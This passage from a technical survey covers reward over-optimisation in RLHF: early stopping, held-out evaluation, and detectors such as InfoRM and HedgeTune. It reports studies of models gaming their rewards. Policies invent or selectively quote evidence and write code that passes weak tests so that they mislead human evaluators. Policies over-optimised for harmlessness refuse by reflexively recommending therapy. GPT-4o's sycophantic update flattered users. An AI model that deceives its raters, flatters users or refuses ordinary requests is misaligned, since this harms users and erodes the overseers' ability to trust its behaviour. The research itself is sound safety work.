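The second square root measures only movement at right angles to the proxy arrow. Karwowski and colleagues had derived a similar penalty for the unweighted polytope, to find the best worst-case policy anywhere, not just on one path. The tighter bound reaches zero at the same point as the older one, so a developer who stops when the guarantee runs out would stop at the same time with either. When used in training, the tighter bound gave better worst-case rewards than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments. The developer still has to assume a value for the correlation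 r.

Penalties of this kind can also fail at every weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in small grid environments whether any weight on the occupancy penalty ranks a truly good policy above both the safe starting policy and one that exploits the reward. In many cases, no weight did. Suppose the starting policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the good policy earns 12 at a distance of 4 from it, and the exploiting policy earns 20 at a distance of 6. The good policy then ranks above the starting policy only at weights below 0.5, and above the exploiting policy only at weights above 4.

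*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* generalizes these guarantees. If a known function bounds the proxy's error at each distance from the base model, then limiting that distance also limits how much the proxy can overestimate quality. The paper treats finding such a function for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

Karwowski and colleagues sketch one way to gather the missing information during training. When the stopping condition is met, the developer collects more evaluations of the true reward, uses them to build a more accurate proxy with a smaller angle, and continues training. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the angle shrinks towards zero, but they did not test it on a language model.

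## Early stopping by held-out evaluation in language-model training

Developers can save copies of a language model during training, score each copy with a measure that training does not optimise, and keep the one that scores highest. Unlike the guaranteed stopping rule, which they can't apply to a language model, this method has no guarantee, and the result depends on how good the measure is.

### The procedure

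1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will train on, and divide them into a selection set and a test set.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Generate answers to the selection prompts with each checkpoint and score them with the held-out measure.
4. Stop when the score has not improved for a fixed number of evaluations, called the *patience*.
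5. Go back to the checkpoint with the highest score.
6. Score that checkpoint once on the test set, and report this second score.

Frequent evaluation helps to find the point where held-out performance peaks, but it can take a lot of compute. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, scored their policies on 2,000 prompts every 300 training steps. Training one configuration through four rounds took about 35 hours on one processor, and scoring its answers with a gold reward model took another 18. Evaluation would take a smaller share of the time for a large policy, since theirs had 410 million parameters and the gold model had 7 billion.

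### Picking the best of ten noisy scores

A score from a limited number of prompts contains chance error. With 200 prompts and a win rate near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The table shows an invented run with errors of roughly that size.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate (%) | 52 | 56 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
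| Measured win rate (%) | 53 | 52 | 61 | 67 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 57 | 49 | 47 |

Checkpoint 4 has the highest measured score, 67%. It is a good choice because its true win rate, 61%, is only one point below the best. But the measured score is six points too high. The highest of several noisy scores usually reflects chance as well as quality.

Stopping the first time the measured score falls would be much worse, because the score drops from 53% to 52% at the second checkpoint while the policy is still improving. With a patience of two evaluations, training continues past this dip and stops at checkpoint 6.

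If all ten checkpoints had a true win rate of 60% and independent errors, the highest measured score would average about 65.3%. A developer who picked the best of 100 such checkpoints, from ten runs with different settings, would see about 68.7%. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the overstatement for ten checkpoints falls from 5.3 points to 1.7. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint also helps, because an unusually easy set then raises all the scores together without affecting the choice. Averaging each score with its two neighbours would still select checkpoint 4 in the table, but its score would be 62.7%, much closer to the true win rate.

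The test set removes the selection bias, since its errors played no part in the choice, but any consistent errors in the measure remain. If a judge overrates lists, a checkpoint that writes many lists will score too high on both the test set and the set used to choose the checkpoint.

Still, choosing a checkpoint exploits such errors much less than training does, because a choice among ten checkpoints passes at most 3.3 bits of information from the measure to the final policy, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to many thousands of scores.

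### Which measure to hold out

| Measure | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward model, trained on separate preference data | Low per answer, but each reward model gets less data | Mistakes that labellers make throughout the data |
| Fresh human ratings | High, and slow to collect | Errors that raters can't find in the time they have |
| Language-model judge | Moderate | The judge's own preferences, such as for longer answers |
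| Task benchmarks | Low once the tasks exist | Anything the tasks leave out, such as flattery |

Benchmarks can also give false alarms. For example, the PPO policy of Xu and colleagues failed coding tests, probably because of the format of its answers.

The best stopping point can also depend on the measure used. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for InstructGPT, the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after one epoch, but longer training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. They trained for 16 epochs and chose the final model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. This was reasonable because reinforcement learning had not yet begun to exploit the reward model, but the same score would be a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning.

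### Splitting the preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested the cheapest of these measures, a second reward model, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimised policies against the *train* reward models and used the *test* reward models only to score the results. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

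Early in training, the scores from the train and test reward models agreed closely. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the train reward model's average score was higher. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

A gap between the train and test scores shows that part of the policy's gain comes from errors specific to the training half, but quality may not have started to fall. If the train score rises from 2 to 3 while the test score rises from 1.9 to 2.3, the policy is still improving by the held-out measure. The gap is therefore an early warning, and it is better to stop when the test score peaks.

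The split also leaves each reward model with only half the comparisons to learn from, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons make a reward model considerably harder to exploit. A developer could find the stopping point with the split models and then train a new reward model on all the data, but with the new model, training could probably run longer before quality falls.

Bai and colleagues do not consider the experiment conclusive, since the two reward models may fail in the same ways. In their data, crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Both halves would contain this preference, so the test model could reward invented links just as the train model does.

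The researchers also had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two checkpoints each proposed a reply at every turn, and the crowdworkers chose the better one. They used these choices to compute Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and found that the reward model had predicted much larger improvements than these scores showed.

Much of the discrepancy came from the prompts. In the reward model's evaluation, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation conducted by other models. In the human test, the checkpoints wrote every reply, so the conversations developed differently. When the researchers applied the same reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its estimates came much closer to the human ones. An evaluation on held-out prompts can therefore be misleading even when its measure is sound.

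Averaging over different kinds of prompt can also hide that a policy is over-optimised for one goal and under-optimised for another. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that these policies were over-optimised for harmlessness but still under-optimised for helpfulness. No single stopping time suits both goals in such a run. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

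### An indicator from inside the reward model

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) proposes detecting exploitation from how a reward model represents each response. An ordinary reward model's internal representation contains many details unrelated to people's preferences. The InfoRM reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, 128 in its best configuration, and calculates the reward from that list. Its training loss includes a penalty on the information the list retains, similar to a KL penalty, which encourages the model to keep only what helps predict preferences. This design is called an *information bottleneck*.

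Each response is then a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from those of the SFT model. The *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI) measures this in three steps:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters of nearby points, and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the distance d_i from the centre of cluster i to the nearest SFT response.
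3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, n_i, and add up the results: CSI = Σ n_i · d_i.

For example, if 100 responses form one cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response, the CSI is 50. If 20 of them move to a new cluster whose centre is 10 from the nearest SFT response, and the other 80 don't move, the CSI rises to 240.

Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only to monitor it. On prompts about helpfulness, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They repeated the analysis on 16 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as exploits if they were too cautious, departed from what the user wanted, or had a lot of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of these responses were outliers in InfoRM's representation.

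The agreement between the CSI and the outliers is weak evidence by itself, because the CSI measures outliers. The link to quality depends on GPT-4's labels, which cover only known kinds of exploit. Flattery or padding already common in the SFT model's answers would not produce outliers, while an unusually good answer might. The CSI also fails with ordinary reward models, whose representations contain many harmless outliers.

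Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that it treats all isolated points as one cluster, because the clustering algorithm gives them the same label. If isolated exploits lie on opposite sides of the SFT responses, their centre can fall near those responses, making the measured distance small. The CSI should therefore work best when the exploits resemble one another.

Miao and colleagues describe an algorithm that stops training when a change in the CSI is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes, and keeps the previous checkpoint. After changes of 2, 3 and 1, for example, a change of 25 would stop training because it is 12.5 times the average. A steady drift would never trigger the rule, and even if each change were double the last, training would not stop until the eleventh change. They do not compare the algorithm's stopping points with the checkpoints that judges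 liked best.

A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), replaces clustering with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a response lies from the average SFT response relative to how much SFT responses vary in each direction. If SFT responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two vary independently, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Exploits had much larger distances than normal responses across four language models and 15 datasets. The distance is computed for each response separately, so isolated exploits no longer cancel out.

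The researchers then subtracted the distance from the reward during training. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy on 39.2% of harmlessness prompts and the policy trained on InfoRM without this penalty on 16.3%, with ties on the rest. The margin was smaller on helpfulness prompts, at 28.2% to 24.2%. Once the distance is part of the reward, the policy learns to keep it small, so the distance is no longer a held-out measure and the developer needs a different one to choose the checkpoint.

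### Choosing n for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has no checkpoints, but a developer still has to decide how hard to optimise by choosing n. A larger n raises the chance that the highest-scoring response has been scored too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest score in a set of checkpoints is misleading for the same reason.

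Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n with the highest average true reward. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, but only once. Every candidate in best-of-n sampling comes from the reference model, so one sample can be reweighted for any n. A response whose proxy score is higher than a fraction u of the reference model's responses gets the weight

n · u^(n−1).

At n = 10, the top response counts almost ten times as much as it would in a plain average, while a response at the median counts 0.02 times as much. No such formula exists for a policy in training, because nobody knows in advance how each update will change its responses. Each checkpoint therefore needs new responses and ratings.

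According to the formula, calibrating with 1,000 rated responses makes the estimate for n = 10 about as precise as a plain average of 190 ratings. For n = 100, the estimate is about as precise as an average of 20. It is therefore least reliable at large n, where exploitation is most likely.

The same method can tune *soft best-of-n*, which chooses among the n candidates at random but favours higher proxy scores. If n is too large, weakening this preference can compensate. The method can also tune *best-of-Poisson*, which draws n at random for each prompt. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 at equal average reward. In principle, a developer could use it to estimate how strongly to optimise before training anything. But the approximation result assumes that proxy rewards are uniformly distributed. Replacing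 each score with its percentile satisfies this assumption, but also bounds the reward, so the optimal policy is no longer the one for the raw score.

As n increases, the average true reward under best-of-n can fall and then rise again. Suppose only responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward, and those above the 99th, are good. The chance that best-of-n selects a good response is 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 63% again at n = 100. This contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that would simplify the search for the best n. It states that the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward is. The claim does hold for best-of-n if quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. Experiments have mostly found a single rise and fall, but a developer who stops searching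 at the first decline is assuming that true reward won't recover at a larger n.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place. *Iterated RLHF* tries to correct them by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model and optimising again. Bai and colleagues repeated this process roughly weekly. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy whose reward model was also trained on answers from later policies.

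Wolf and colleagues studied how over-optimisation changes over repeated rounds of training. They ran four rounds with small open models and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually became negative. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. A stopping point measured in the first round would therefore end later rounds too early.

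Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of this advantage comes from having more data. But training on only the latest comparisons, or on a constant-size sample from all rounds, also greatly improved on the first round, so comparisons of answers from a more recent policy help even when the amount of data stays the same.

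Improvements became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together than their full distributions did. In every round, the distributions separated again at high KL divergence, so a developer who compares only averages may miss errors among the highest scores.

Retraining did not reliably repair a policy that had over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from weights halfway between those of earlier policies worked better, but did not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable, though it discards what the policy has learned. Early stopping therefore matters more when a developer plans to continue from the same policy.

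The gold model in this experiment both labelled the comparisons and scored the final answers, so the new reward models were learning to imitate the measure used to evaluate them. With human labellers, repeated rounds could also train the reward model to reproduce the labellers' mistakes more accurately.

### When human ratings get worse

Training can also make human ratings less reliable as a held-out measure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared human judgements with known correct answers before and after PPO on two tasks. The model either answered a question about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, or wrote a program for a difficult problem.

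For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, and the other was trained on general chat preferences. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

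The researchers recruited 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the programs. Participants had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
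|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A developer who chose between the two checkpoints by approval would keep the later one and believe the model had improved substantially. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

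The trained policies made their mistakes harder to find. On the reading task, they invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but was still partly wrong. The reward models were trained on human judgements, so features that misled the reward model often misled people too.

The programming result depends partly on a reward the researchers designed to resemble a hurried evaluation, although this reward agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another. The policies were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. People with more time would probably find more errors. For tasks like these, the full set of unit tests or a carefully checked answer is a better measure than approval, but many ordinary chat requests have no such check.

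OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the updated model was too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI had approved the update.

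The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tested the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

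OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model, not choosing among saved checkpoints, but the decision depended on the same kind of evidence. The user test was separate from training in that different people rated different answers, but it still measured whether users liked the model in the short term, which the thumbs-up signal also rewarded. The testers' doubts were informal and came from few people, but they were the evidence least tied to the training reward. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user tests look good.
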